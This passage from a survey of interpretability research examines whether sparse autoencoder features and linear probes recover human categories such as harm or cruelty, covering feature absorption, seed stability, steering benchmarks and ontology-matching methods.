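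Researchers also make choices before training starts. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that they set the size of the dictionary without knowing how many features the model has. They also choose the text. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on a random sample of activations with SAEs trained on one chosen to be as spread out as possible. The spread-out sample gave features with better descriptions in 79% of comparisons, but the random sample gave better reconstructions. So the data that make a dictionary easiest to read may not make it most faithful to the model. The squared error is also a choice, because it depends on a metric, as k-means does.

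### Splitting

When researchers enlarge a dictionary, one broad feature often splits into several narrower ones. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that a dictionary for Google's Gemma-2-2B had separate features for words beginning with a lowercase "l" and for those beginning with a capital "L". They don't consider such splitting a serious problem, because anyone looking for "starts with L" can easily find both features and combine them.

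Recombining the pieces of a concept is harder when the concept isn't a single direction. The months, like the days of the week, form a circle in some models, which takes two dimensions. Two perpendicular directions are enough to reconstruct every point on a circle of radius 1, but a point halfway between them has an L1 penalty of 0.71 + 0.71 ≈ 1.41. A new direction pointing straight at it would reduce the penalty to 1. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) proved in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* that the L1 penalty can favour extra directions in this way even when the existing ones suffice.

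In Mistral-7B, 77 features of an ordinary sparse autoencoder responded to the names of months. The 12 that contributed most to the circle of months made up only 28% of the 77 features' activity. An alternative method learns groups of directions and allows only a fixed number of groups to be active at once. One of its groups contained the whole circle in calendar order. The method also reduced feature absorption in GPT-2, but its reconstructions were worse.

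### Absorption

In splitting, the narrow features together still cover the broad concept. In absorption, a feature appears to stand for a broad concept but does not activate on some instances of that concept. The L1 penalty can also cause absorption.

Suppose a model represents "harm" with a direction h and "torture" with a direction t, both of length 1 and at right angles. Torture always involves harm, so a text about torture has the activation h + t. A dictionary with separate features for h and t reconstructs this activation perfectly with each feature at 1, for a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature pointing along h + t also reconstructs it perfectly, but the penalty is only about 1.41, because h + t has length √2. The "harm" feature then has to be zero on this text, or the reconstruction would contain too much harm.

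Suppose 100 texts involve harm and 5 of them are about torture. The penalty is 95 + 10 = 105 for the separate features and 95 + 7.1 = 102.1 for the merged version. Training therefore favors a "harm" feature that means "harm, except torture". A researcher reading its strongest examples would see assaults and poisonings, and would reasonably name it "harm". Those examples would not show that a monitor built on the feature would miss every case of torture.

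No study described here reports this for torture, but Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in spelling. One feature for Gemma-2-2B was active on most words that begin with "s" but not on "short", where a feature for that specific word was active instead. The "short" feature's direction was only slightly aligned with the "starts with S" direction (a cosine of 0.12, about a fifth of the main feature's), but the feature was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S". Switching it off made the model much less likely to give the right first letter. Switching it off had little effect once its "starts with S" part had been removed, so the model was using that information even though the main "starts with S" feature was inactive.

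To find the cause, Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on artificial data made from four known directions. It recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one occurred only together with another, as torture does with harm, the SAE merged them, and the researchers proved that merging lowers the loss in this setting. They then found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds released by others. Absorption was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the main feature does not activate at all and one other feature accounts for most of the effect. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, adds a measure for partial absorption.

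The specific concept can also disappear into the general one. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, worked out when this is cheaper. Let each kind of harm be the shared direction "harm" plus a distinctive part of length α, with all these directions at right angles. Let k kinds occur in one text, and let each active feature cost a fixed amount λ. Separate features cost λk. A single "harm" feature costs λ, plus α²k in reconstruction error because it loses all the distinctive parts. The single feature wins if

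λ ≥ α²k/(k − 1).

If α is 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for a text with two kinds of harm and 0.33 for a text with four. If there is only one kind, the formula always favors that kind's own feature. The formula closely matched simulated data in all 30 settings, and SAEs trained on such data switched about where it predicted in 12 of 16 cases. However, the formula compares only two extreme dictionaries, and trained dictionaries often contain a mixture of the two.

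One remedy is to build the hierarchy into the dictionary. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes SAEs trained to reconstruct the activation from their first few features alone, and also from progressively longer portions of the feature list. This pushes general features to the front and favors keeping them active. On artificial data, such an SAE recovered a general concept whose feature in an ordinary SAE did not activate when a more specific concept was present. *Tree SAE* (2026) reports that Matryoshka SAEs and its own tree-shaped design both do better than TopK SAEs on splitting and absorption. But these designs assume that the model's concepts nest, so a hierarchy in the result is weak evidence that they do.

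### Canonical units

If SAEs found the model's own categories, SAEs built in different ways should find mostly the same ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (the features don't break down into simpler ones).

Paulo and Belrose tested whether SAEs trained on the same model learn the same features. They trained two on Pythia-160M with the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They then paired the features of the two SAEs to maximize overall similarity, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. 42% of the features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained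 on the larger Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Across nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of these unshared features made sense to people. For example, one was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. Its partner in the other SAE responded to short strings of characters inside longer words, and the two directions were almost unrelated. So the absence of a feature for a category in one SAE doesn't show that the model lacks that category.

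Leask and colleagues tested whether a dictionary of 768 features for GPT-2 small was complete by adding features to it, one at a time, from a dictionary of 1,536. Features that duplicated something in the smaller dictionary usually made the reconstruction worse, but others improved it, so the smaller dictionary had missed something. For example, only the larger dictionary had a feature for the phrase "make sure". The same thing happened with each larger dictionary, up to 12,288 features.

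The larger dictionaries weren't atomic either. If a model represents three colours and three shapes independently, six features are enough to describe every coloured shape, but each description takes two of them. With nine features, one for each combination, each takes only one, so sparsity favours "blue square" over "blue" and "square". By the same reasoning, a dictionary might contain "harm to a child" even if the model represents "harm" and "child" separately.

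Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people, German things and words that start with a capital E. A language model given only the descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time. These parts may not be atomic, because they come from another SAE that was also trained to be sparse and whose size the researchers chose. They also account for only 55% of the variation among the original directions.

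The features also depend on the amount of training data, even though SAEs trained on different amounts can reconstruct activations about equally well. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words). An SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the activations almost as well as the reference but shared only 2% of its features under a strict test. At 50 million tokens, the overlap was 29%.

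### Subspaces that recur

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many unstable SAE features are different ways of dividing up the same subspace, a flat region of activation space with fewer dimensions than the whole. In the same way, two surveyors could lay grids at different angles over one field, and both grids would describe the same ground even though none of their lines matched.

Across 96 TopK SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and a different seed, about 52% of the features were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs. About 10% were unstable and reappeared in at most 5%. A larger share of features reappeared than in Paulo and Belrose's study, but the model, layer and definition of a match were different.

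Removing the stable features damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features responded more often to fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation, and they were active on fewer tokens (0.18%, compared with 0.44% for stable features). These differences are some reason to ignore unstable features, but not a strong one if the aim is to attach human values to features, because many of the things people care about most are rare in text.

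The directions of the unstable features occupied a smaller subspace than those of the stable ones, and this subspace was similar from run to run. To test whether features sharing a subspace could cause the instability, the researchers made artificial activations from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the directions in one plane. SAEs found the other 80 directions in nearly every run, but the features for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

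This mechanism is plausible, but Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that it explains every unstable feature. The subspace in GPT-2 is also much bigger than a plane. Its effective dimension was 59–65% of the whole space, or roughly 450 to 500 of 768 dimensions, so knowing that a feature lies in it doesn't narrow down the feature's direction much.

Instability varies with the type of SAE. The table gives some of the results for GPT-2. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each feature and set its activation to zero when it falls below that threshold.

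| Type of SAE | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

Paulo and Belrose also found that SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, although another group has reported the opposite. Longer training improves stability only up to a point, and about 8% of the features in the main TopK setting were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues made more stable dictionaries by pooling the features from several runs, keeping the ones that recurred and briefly retraining the result, with almost no loss in reconstruction quality.

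Guessing which features will recur may not require training several SAEs. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) predicted this from six measurements of a single SAE on a small Pythia model. Given one stable and one unstable feature, their classifier ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time, compared with 61% using only how often each feature was active. The best single predictor was how close a feature's direction is to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary.

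Lim and colleagues were surprised to find that features in crowded regions were *more* likely to recur. They had expected crowding to leave more freedom to choose different directions, as one might also expect if instability comes from shared subspaces. They also checked when the matched features were active and found a typical correlation of 0.90, so most of the matches seem to be real. Cosine alone would be weaker evidence, because 0.7 is a fairly loose standard and a new run is bound to put some direction near a crowded feature. In the torture example, the "harm" direction and the merged one have a cosine of 0.71 and would count as a match.

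### Attempts to make dictionaries unique

Even two SAEs with identical dictionaries can represent the same text differently. Suppose both have features for "harm", "torture" and the merged direction. One SAE could represent a text about torture as one unit of "harm" plus one of "torture", and the other as 1.41 units of the merged feature. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello proved in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) that, for some dictionaries, any encoder that reconstructs the data well has an alternative that does equally well but sometimes uses different features.

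They also proved that separate runs must find nearly the same dictionary, and use it in nearly the same way, if three conditions hold. The reconstruction must be good, features that occur together must have nearly perpendicular directions, and the combinations of features must be varied enough. The last condition requires that, for each feature, there can be two texts that share that feature and no other. Separate features for "harm" and "torture" would violate it, because any two texts that share "torture" also share "harm". The theorem therefore doesn't cover dictionaries with separate features for a general concept and its special cases, which is how people would want most moral categories to be represented.

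The practical results are mixed. On artificial data, the most elaborate of the modified SAEs used almost the same features in separate runs, with an overlap of 0.997 out of 1, compared with 0.113 for an ordinary TopK SAE. On activations from Pythia-160M, it scored 0.375 and the ordinary SAE scored 0.398. A simpler change, which lets features take negative values, raised the overlap to 0.631.

Another proposal, the archetypal SAE, requires every direction to be a weighted average of typical activations, which k-means finds beforehand. Its inventors reported in 2025 that this made dictionaries more stable. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) showed that the runs being compared had all started from the same dictionary, so they were similar before training. Agreement between runs is evidence about the model only if the runs could have disagreed. When Brzozowski and Chung gave each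 run a different starting point, archetypal SAEs for Pythia-160M converged more slowly than ordinary TopK SAEs. After 50 million tokens, the average distance from a direction to its nearest counterpart in the other run was about 0.35 for archetypal SAEs and 0.17 for ordinary ones. They used one layer of one language model and didn't try other settings, so archetypal SAEs might do better elsewhere.

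### Are these the model's own categories?

The features in a dictionary change with the seed, the size of the dictionary and the amount of data, which rules out the strong claim that a dictionary is a list of the categories the model uses. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space, and Leask and colleagues advise choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. This is close to how pluralists such as Dupré see natural kinds, except that the classification serves the researcher's aims, not the model's.

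The best reply is that subspaces recur where single features do not. About half of the features in the GPT-2 experiment also recurred. Few features were stable in a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, so the stability in the trained model must depend a lot on what it learned. Eisenstat's theorem about condensation allows for a similar result, in which two learners agree on a collection of concepts as a whole but not on each concept in it.

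This reply supports a weaker claim, that dictionaries reveal which regions of activation space the model uses, while the division of those regions into categories depends partly on the SAE and its designers' choices. That division matters for attaching a value. Suppose every run finds the same subspace for injuries, insults and financial losses. The model then has information about all of them, but the subspace doesn't determine whether an insult counts as harm. Somebody still has to draw that boundary, and will probably need labelled examples.

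A feature can appear in every run and still be wrong. Absorption lowers the loss, so a hundred SAEs with different seeds might all learn "harm, except torture". Comparing seeds can reveal which features depend on the random starting point, but not a bias that all the runs share. A more informative test would be to collect cases that people count as harm but that don't activate the "harm" feature, find out which other features are active, and switch those off to see whether the model's behaviour changes. Chanin and colleagues used this method to discover what had happened to "short".

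## Do probes or learned dictionaries find human concepts more reliably?

A dictionary whose features vary with the seed, or whose "harm" feature misses torture, might still make human categories easier to find. Researchers can test this by training one probe on a model's activations and another on the dictionary's features, then comparing them on the same labelled examples. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) did this with 113 yes-or-no datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. The tasks included recognising basketball players' names, front-page headlines, spam and ungrammatical sentences. Five datasets came from a collection of moral judgements about everyday conduct, duty, justice and virtue, though the labels in one of them showed only whether the text was short.

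An SAE computes its features from the activations, so the features can't add information about a category, but they could make the category easier to learn. By Cover's formula, a linear probe on all the activations can fit about 17,000 times as many labellings of 64 examples as a probe restricted to 16 features. If the dictionary has already isolated the concept, the restricted probe should need fewer examples and be less affected by wrong labels. The advantage is smaller in practice because researchers use the same labels to choose the 16 features from many thousands.

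### The 113 datasets

The main experiments used activations from layer 20 of Google's Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text. The baseline methods were logistic regression, logistic regression on the main directions of variation, nearest neighbours, decision trees (XGBoost) and a small neural network. For the SAE probes, the researchers picked the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the two labels, then fitted a logistic regression to them. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a positive example above a negative one.

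The researchers used what they call the "quiver of arrows" test to check whether adding SAE probes helps someone who already has the five baselines. For each dataset, they chose the method that did best on validation examples and recorded its score on separate test examples, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. If they had instead trained many SAE probes and reported the best test score, some would have won by luck.

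With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced labels, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. The researchers then varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024, and the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. Adding SAE probes did not improve results on average at any setting. They also flipped up to half of the training labels. Because flipped labels make the validation examples unreliable, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe again had no advantage. All these results held on Llama-3.1-8B with a different type of SAE.

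Using only Gemma, they trained probes on one kind of input and tested them on another for eight datasets. They translated three datasets into other languages, altered names or used cartoon characters in three more, and used existing harder versions of the last two. SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. One task was to recognise sentences containing "living room". A feature described as "mentions of living rooms or parlors" scored 0.99 in English but 0.64 on French translations, and it wasn't active at all on the French phrase. Removing features whose descriptions looked irrelevant raised scores on two of the three tasks where the researchers tried it, but only by 0.02 and 0.05, much less than the change of inputs had lowered them.

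An earlier report by Anthropic researchers found a slight advantage for SAE probes, but Kantamneni and colleagues suspect that its baseline was too weak. When the SAE probes and the baselines both used only the last token, SAE probes did better on 2.2% of datasets. This rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text. It fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also use the whole text, through an attention probe that learns which tokens to focus on. On the dataset of everyday moral judgements, the best of six SAE probes scored 0.794, compared with 0.833 for logistic regression and 0.860 for the attention probe.

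Better dictionaries might change these results, but progress has been slow so far. Across eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, probing scores rose slightly, but the trend was not statistically significant. Two later papers reused the 113 tasks. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that its new training objective didn't improve results when probes could use at most five features. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) describes dictionaries that are more consistent across random seeds but perform only about as well on them as the strongest SAEs. So a more reproducible dictionary doesn't necessarily match human categories better.

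There is a theoretical reason to expect more from dictionaries than from probes. Suppose a model tracks a million concepts, 100 of which are active at once. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a suitable nonlinear method can recover them from about 920 dimensions, while a linear probe needs about 20,000. A linear probe can also work on familiar combinations of concepts and fail on new ones. In the paper's artificial data, training paired the first concept with the second and the second with the third, and the test paired the first with the third.

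SAEs failed this test as well, mainly because of the directions they had learned. A method that recomputes the best few features for each input did almost perfectly when given the true directions, but it didn't fix the failure when given the SAEs' directions. On activations from a small Pythia model, the same method with a separately learned dictionary was the only unsupervised approach that beat probing the activations directly. These results suggest that the problem is more with how SAEs learn directions than with using a dictionary.

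### Detecting a concept and steering with it

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting 500 concepts in two Gemma models and for steering the models towards them. The concepts came from published descriptions of SAE features, which ought to favour SAEs. GPT-4o-mini wrote texts that expressed each concept, and the supervised methods learned from 144 examples per concept. For steering, a language model gave each response three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so it is zero if any of the three is zero.

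| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance) | Steering (0 to 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The linear probe ranks near the top for detection but steers worse than either kind of SAE feature, as the example of cats and happiness would suggest. Using labels to choose the SAE feature raised its detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so much of the original deficit came from bad descriptions. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that recognised Italian places with a score of 0.989 but was described as "names of researchers and scientific authors". Simple word counts did nearly as well as the better SAE feature in AxBench, so many of these concepts can be detected from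 vocabulary alone. Moral concepts may be harder to detect this way, because people can describe a betrayal without using the word "betrayal".

Choosing features with labels did not improve steering. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) offer an explanation in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. Some features mainly respond to words in the input, others mainly change what the model writes, and few do both well. One feature in Gemma is strongly active on the word "primary", but increasing it makes the model repeat "school". Another is not especially active on words about hair, but increasing it produces a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

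They therefore scored each feature by increasing it on a neutral prompt and checking whether the words associated with it became more likely. After they discarded low-scoring features, the average steering score in layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B was 0.470, compared with 0.140 for SAEs in AxBench. Their own unfiltered run already scored 0.387, so about three quarters of the gain must come from other differences in the setup. In layer 20, the filter accounts for most of the improvement. Filtering also drops concepts from the average, so the higher score is little help to someone who needs one of the dropped concepts.

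Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, go further, reporting that SAEs *can* outperform simple baselines. They matched SAE features to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They kept pairs in which the tag was common, the feature passed a version of the output test, and the match was among the 50 best. On several of the forums, steering with these features worked about as well as LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights, did in AxBench. It still worked less well than prompting.

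This setup is an easier test than AxBench. AxBench starts with a concept and measures how well each method can steer towards it, while Jørgensen and Hansen start with concepts the dictionary represents well. Their tags are also simpler than AxBench's concepts, and prompting improved with them too. They reran prompting and ordinary SAE steering but took the other baseline scores from AxBench, so we don't yet know how difference of means would do on the same tags. They also count tuning the steering strength for each feature as a change from AxBench, although Wu and colleagues say they tuned it for each concept. The result shows that some SAE features have strong effects that match a human label, but not that a dictionary will have such a feature for a concept chosen in advance.

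### Dictionaries fitted to human concepts

If a dictionary has no feature for a category, researchers can make it learn one. In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) first trained an ordinary SAE on a version of GPT-2 they had fine-tuned to answer questions about 1,000 invented people. They then used labels to reserve one feature for each of six relations, such as birth city and university. The extra training rewarded each reserved feature for activating on questions about its relation, and penalised the 10,000 other features for carrying the same information. Swapping one reserved feature for another changed the answer as intended 94.8% of the time. In the ordinary SAE, no single feature was specific to any of the six relations.

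This seems to provide what one would want for attaching a value, a named feature that guides what the model does. But the labels created the one-to-one match between features and relations, as the paper acknowledges, so the match is not evidence that GPT-2 divides up questions this way. Someone could presumably reserve a feature for an arbitrary category like "footwear under $100" just as easily. The reserved features also inherit any mistakes in the labels, as a probe does. The training assumes that each question is about exactly one relation, so it would need changes to handle moral categories, because the same act can be both harmful and unfair.

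Wu and colleagues built a fully supervised dictionary by training a separate direction for each of about 16,000 concept descriptions. This is in effect a large collection of probes, and it can only contain concepts that someone has already listed. Using labels to choose among the features of an ordinary SAE is a milder form of supervision, because it doesn't change the features themselves. But the selection rules that *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) uses as baselines all require someone to decide what to compare. One such rule picks the features whose average activity differs most between two sets of texts.

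### Known and unknown categories

All these comparisons score how well a method recovers categories that people chose, and they give the probe labelled examples of the category it has to find. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) points out that AxBench assumes one fixed list of concepts, although unsupervised methods generally discover different ones. Probes and dictionaries can give very different results for the same concept. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a probe predicted errors in the reconstructed direction of particles with a score of 0.925, so the information was present, but no single SAE feature passed the tests for that concept.

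Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the negative results concern concepts known in advance, while SAEs are most useful for discovering unknown ones. By "unknown" they mean that the researcher can't say beforehand which concept answers the question, even if the concept is familiar. One project they describe used an SAE to find what makes people click on news headlines. Its hypotheses held up statistically more often than those from topic models or from prompting a language model. Another project studied human ratings of AI responses and found that people often preferred toxic responses and tended to reject those that emphasised environmental sustainability. Anyone training a model on such ratings would want to know this, but might not think to test for it.

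This suggests using dictionaries to find candidate categories and probes to test them. A feature with gaps can still suggest a good hypothesis, which researchers can check by labelling new examples themselves, but the same gaps would be dangerous in a monitor. Peng and colleagues discuss the objection that the most important problems may involve concepts we already know. That is partly true of human values, since people can already name harm and fairness. But a dictionary could reveal that a model's category of harm includes something nobody would have listed.

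To show that a dictionary revealed a category that probes missed, researchers would need to find a feature nobody had looked for, confirm its description on new data, and intervene on it to show that the model uses it. They would also need to draw up a reasonable list of candidate categories beforehand and show that probes for those categories had not already found it. A probe trained after the discovery will often detect the category well, so its success would not count against the dictionary.

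The best candidate that Peng and colleagues describe comes from a language model writing a rhyming couplet, whose first line ended in "grab it" and second in "rabbit". Before the model began the second line, features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active, and interventions confirmed that the model was planning its rhyme. This example meets every condition except the last. A researcher who suspected planning could have trained a probe for the coming rhyme, and without a competing list of probes, we can't tell whether anyone would have.

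Kantamneni and colleagues also tested SAEs on a standard dataset of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical. One SAE feature was active on sentences that looked ungrammatical, including some labelled grammatical, such as "He will can go". The researchers had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority disagreed with 25% of the labels. On the sentences with disputed labels, the feature agreed with the majority considerably more often than logistic regression did. The SAE had learned the feature's direction without the labels, so it could not have copied their mistakes.

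However, the researchers had already named grammaticality as a category, and they also found mislabelled sentences with logistic regression. The two methods were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the feature must have been less accurate than logistic regression on the correctly labelled ones.

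## How can one system of categories be matched to another?

A dictionary feature rarely picks out exactly the texts that people would put under one label. It may cover only part of the human category, include texts outside it, or both, and a single accuracy score doesn't show which. Database designers have a similar problem when two organisations want to combine their records but have categorised the same subject differently. Computer scientists call this task ontology matching, and they usually match ontologies that people wrote.

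Shvaiko and Euzenat (2013), in *Ontology Matching*, use the example of one online shop buying another. The first shop's ontology includes the classes Product, Book and Person, and the second's includes Monograph and Human. Before anyone can search both catalogues together, someone has to work out how these classes are related. A correspondence is a claim that one entity from each ontology stand in a particular relation, such as equivalence, "more general than" or disjointness (having no members in common), usually with a confidence between 0 and 1. The correspondence (Book, Monograph, more general than, 0.9) means that every monograph is probably a book, though some books may not be monographs. A set of correspondences is called an alignment.

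Matching programs compare the names of classes, for example by counting how many letters must change to turn one name into the other. This finds "organisation" and "organization" but misses "Person" and "Human", so many programs also use a thesaurus. They also compare structure, on the assumption that two classes are more likely to match if their parent classes do. Finally, they compare instances, which are the individual items in each class. If two shops sell Albert Camus's *La Chute*, and one lists it under Book and the other under Monograph, that is some evidence that the two classes are related.

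Some programs then check whether the correspondences contradict one another. Suppose two ontologies describe academic conferences. Chair is a kind of Person in the first but a kind of Equipment in the second, where nothing can be both a person and equipment. If a program matches Chair with Chair and Person with Person, anything in the merged Chair class would have to be both, so the class must be empty. An alignment that forces a class to be empty is called incoherent. Automated reasoning can detect the contradiction but can't identify which correspondence is wrong, since dropping the correct one (Person with Person) would also remove the contradiction.

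### Scores against a reference

Researchers score an alignment by comparing it with a reference alignment, usually one that experts made by hand. Precision is the share of the program's correspondences that are in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference correspondences that the program found. The F-measure is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R).

The Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI) has compared matching programs in this way since 2004. *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025* (Abd Nikooie Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2025) covers 20 programs. One long-running test is to match 2,744 classes of mouse anatomy with 3,304 classes of human anatomy. The best program, Matcha, had a precision of 95.1% and a recall of 93.1%. Many of the matches are easy to find, since pairing identical names alone gives a recall of 62.2% with almost perfect precision.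 With those pairs left out, Matcha's recall was 82%.

Matcha's alignment was also incoherent. Only four of the 11 programs produced coherent alignments, and all four were versions of LogMap. On a test with seven ontologies about conferences, where names help less, the program with the best F-measure (0.65) produced alignments with 107 consistency violations, while LogMap scored 0.64 with none. So a program's correspondences can agree well with the reference when checked one at a time, even if they can't all be true.

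Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues say the established methods have reached a plateau. Language models have helped modestly so far. LogMapLLM uses one only to check the correspondences that LogMap is unsure about, a method that Lushnei et al. (2026) tested on several OAEI tasks. On anatomy, it raised LogMap's precision from 91.7% to 96.4%, while recall fell by less than a percentage point. *Agent-OM Results for OAEI 2025* (Qiang, Wang and Taylor, 2025) describes a program that relies much more heavily on language models. The program came second on anatomy, with an F-measure of 0.92, but fourth on conferences, where it had the most consistency violations of any program. These results are from 2025, so programs built on current models might do better.

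A less popular test is closer to the problem of matching a neural network's categories. In it, programs must match records that each link a drug, a gene variant and an effect on the patient. The records have no names, so a program has to compare what they are linked to. LogMap matched none of them. When the organisers added names, LogMap matched the records, but changing the links did not change its answers, so it was apparently using only the names. Matcha could match two unnamed records but ran out of memory on the full test.

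### Broader, narrower and overlapping categories

Many programs assume that each class has at most one match in the other ontology. This suits anatomy, where the mouse liver matches the human liver. The first version of the program in *Open Ontologies* (2026) proposed 12,557 matches for the anatomy test, and only about one in ten was right. Limiting each class to one match and adding stricter rules about names made the program very precise but reduced its recall from 84.6% to 73.3%.

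The assumption works badly when people have divided up a subject for different purposes. In 2025 the OAEI added a test that uses the standards companies follow to classify products. For one pair of standards, the reference lists 255 equivalent classes, 1,627 cases where one class includes another, and 17,738 partial overlaps. A program that found all the equivalences and nothing else would find 1.3% of the relations in the reference. On the five pairs of product standards, the best program's average F-measure was 0.09, or 0.13 under a scoring rule that gives credit for partly correct relations.

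In *AgentMap*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between equivalence and inclusion more directly. Their program, built on the language model GPT-4.1-mini, looks for a concept's equivalent in another ontology or, if there isn't one, for the narrowest category that includes it. To test inclusion, they deleted the equivalent concept from the target ontology, which made its parent the right answer. Across four pairs of medical and food ontologies, the program got 75–98% of the equivalences right but only 17–51% of the inclusions. Even when they told it that the answer was a broader category, it found the right one only 28–56% of the time.

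Some of these errors would be harmless, because the program gets no credit for naming a grandparent category instead of the parent. But the weakness also appears elsewhere. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Macilenti and colleagues in which a prompt that had worked on OAEI tests lost most of its accuracy on a larger, unpublished alignment and failed on matches between broader and narrower categories.

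Sometimes a class in one ontology matches a combination of terms in another. One conference ontology has the class AcceptedPaper, while another has only Paper, Decision and Acceptance, so the match is "a paper that has a decision that is an acceptance". In one OAEI test in 2025, the organisers checked such matches by hand for a set of conference ontologies. Matcha, the only program to take part, got none right. Matcha and another program, CMatch, had some success on other tests, which scored answers by their similarity to the reference answers.

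### Matching a feature to "cruelty"

To match a language model's dictionary features to human categories, researchers' best option is to give people and the model the same texts and compare which ones they pick out. Comparing names is nearly useless, because a feature's name is already a human category. Comparing structure isn't much better, since distances between features can change without changing the model's predictions, and a general feature may stop being active when a more specific one takes its place.

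Suppose people read 200 texts and label 40 of them as describing cruelty. Feature A is active on 25 texts, all among the 40. Feature B is active on 60 texts, of which 36 are among the 40. Precision is the share of the feature's texts that people labelled as cruelty, and recall is the share of the cruelty texts on which the feature is active. The Jaccard overlap between the feature's texts and the cruelty texts is the number in both groups divided by the number in at least one, so it is 1 only if the groups are identical.

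| | Feature A | Feature B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precision | 25/25 = 1.00 | 36/60 = 0.60 |
| Recall | 25/40 = 0.625 | 36/40 = 0.90 |
| Jaccard overlap | 25/40 = 0.625 | 36/64 = 0.5625 |

Feature A matches "cruelty" better than B by Jaccard overlap, but neither feature is equivalent to it. A is included in the human category, because every text that activates it is about cruelty, but 15 texts about cruelty don't activate it. A might be a feature for physical cruelty. B comes closer to including the human category, but it misses four texts about cruelty and activates on 24 that aren't, so "overlap" is the safer description. B might respond to suffering in general, which would explain why it activates on texts about illness or accidents.

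The distinction matters for attaching a value because a system that penalised A would miss 37.5% of the cruelty in the sample, while one that penalised B would catch most of it but also penalise 24 texts with no cruelty in them. Someone has to read those 24 texts and the 15 that A misses to find out what each feature adds or leaves out.

One-to-one matching could also miss a better match. If feature C were active on exactly the 15 texts that A misses, then "A or C" would match cruelty perfectly. A program that allowed only one feature per category would choose A and discard C. But a dictionary with thousands of features has so many combinations that some will fit 40 texts by chance, so "A or C" would need to be tested on new texts.

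These scores also depend on how common cruelty is in the sample. Suppose it appears in 100 of the next 10,000 texts instead of a fifth of them. At the same rates, B would be active on 90 of the 100 and on 15% of the other 9,900, or 1,485 texts. Its precision would fall from 60% to about 6%. A's perfect precision could fall too. A feature active on 1.9% of texts without cruelty would have about a 5% chance of being inactive on all 160 in the sample. At that rate, it would be active on about 188 of the 9,900, three times as many as the roughly 62 texts about cruelty it would find.

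### Carrying a goal into a new ontology

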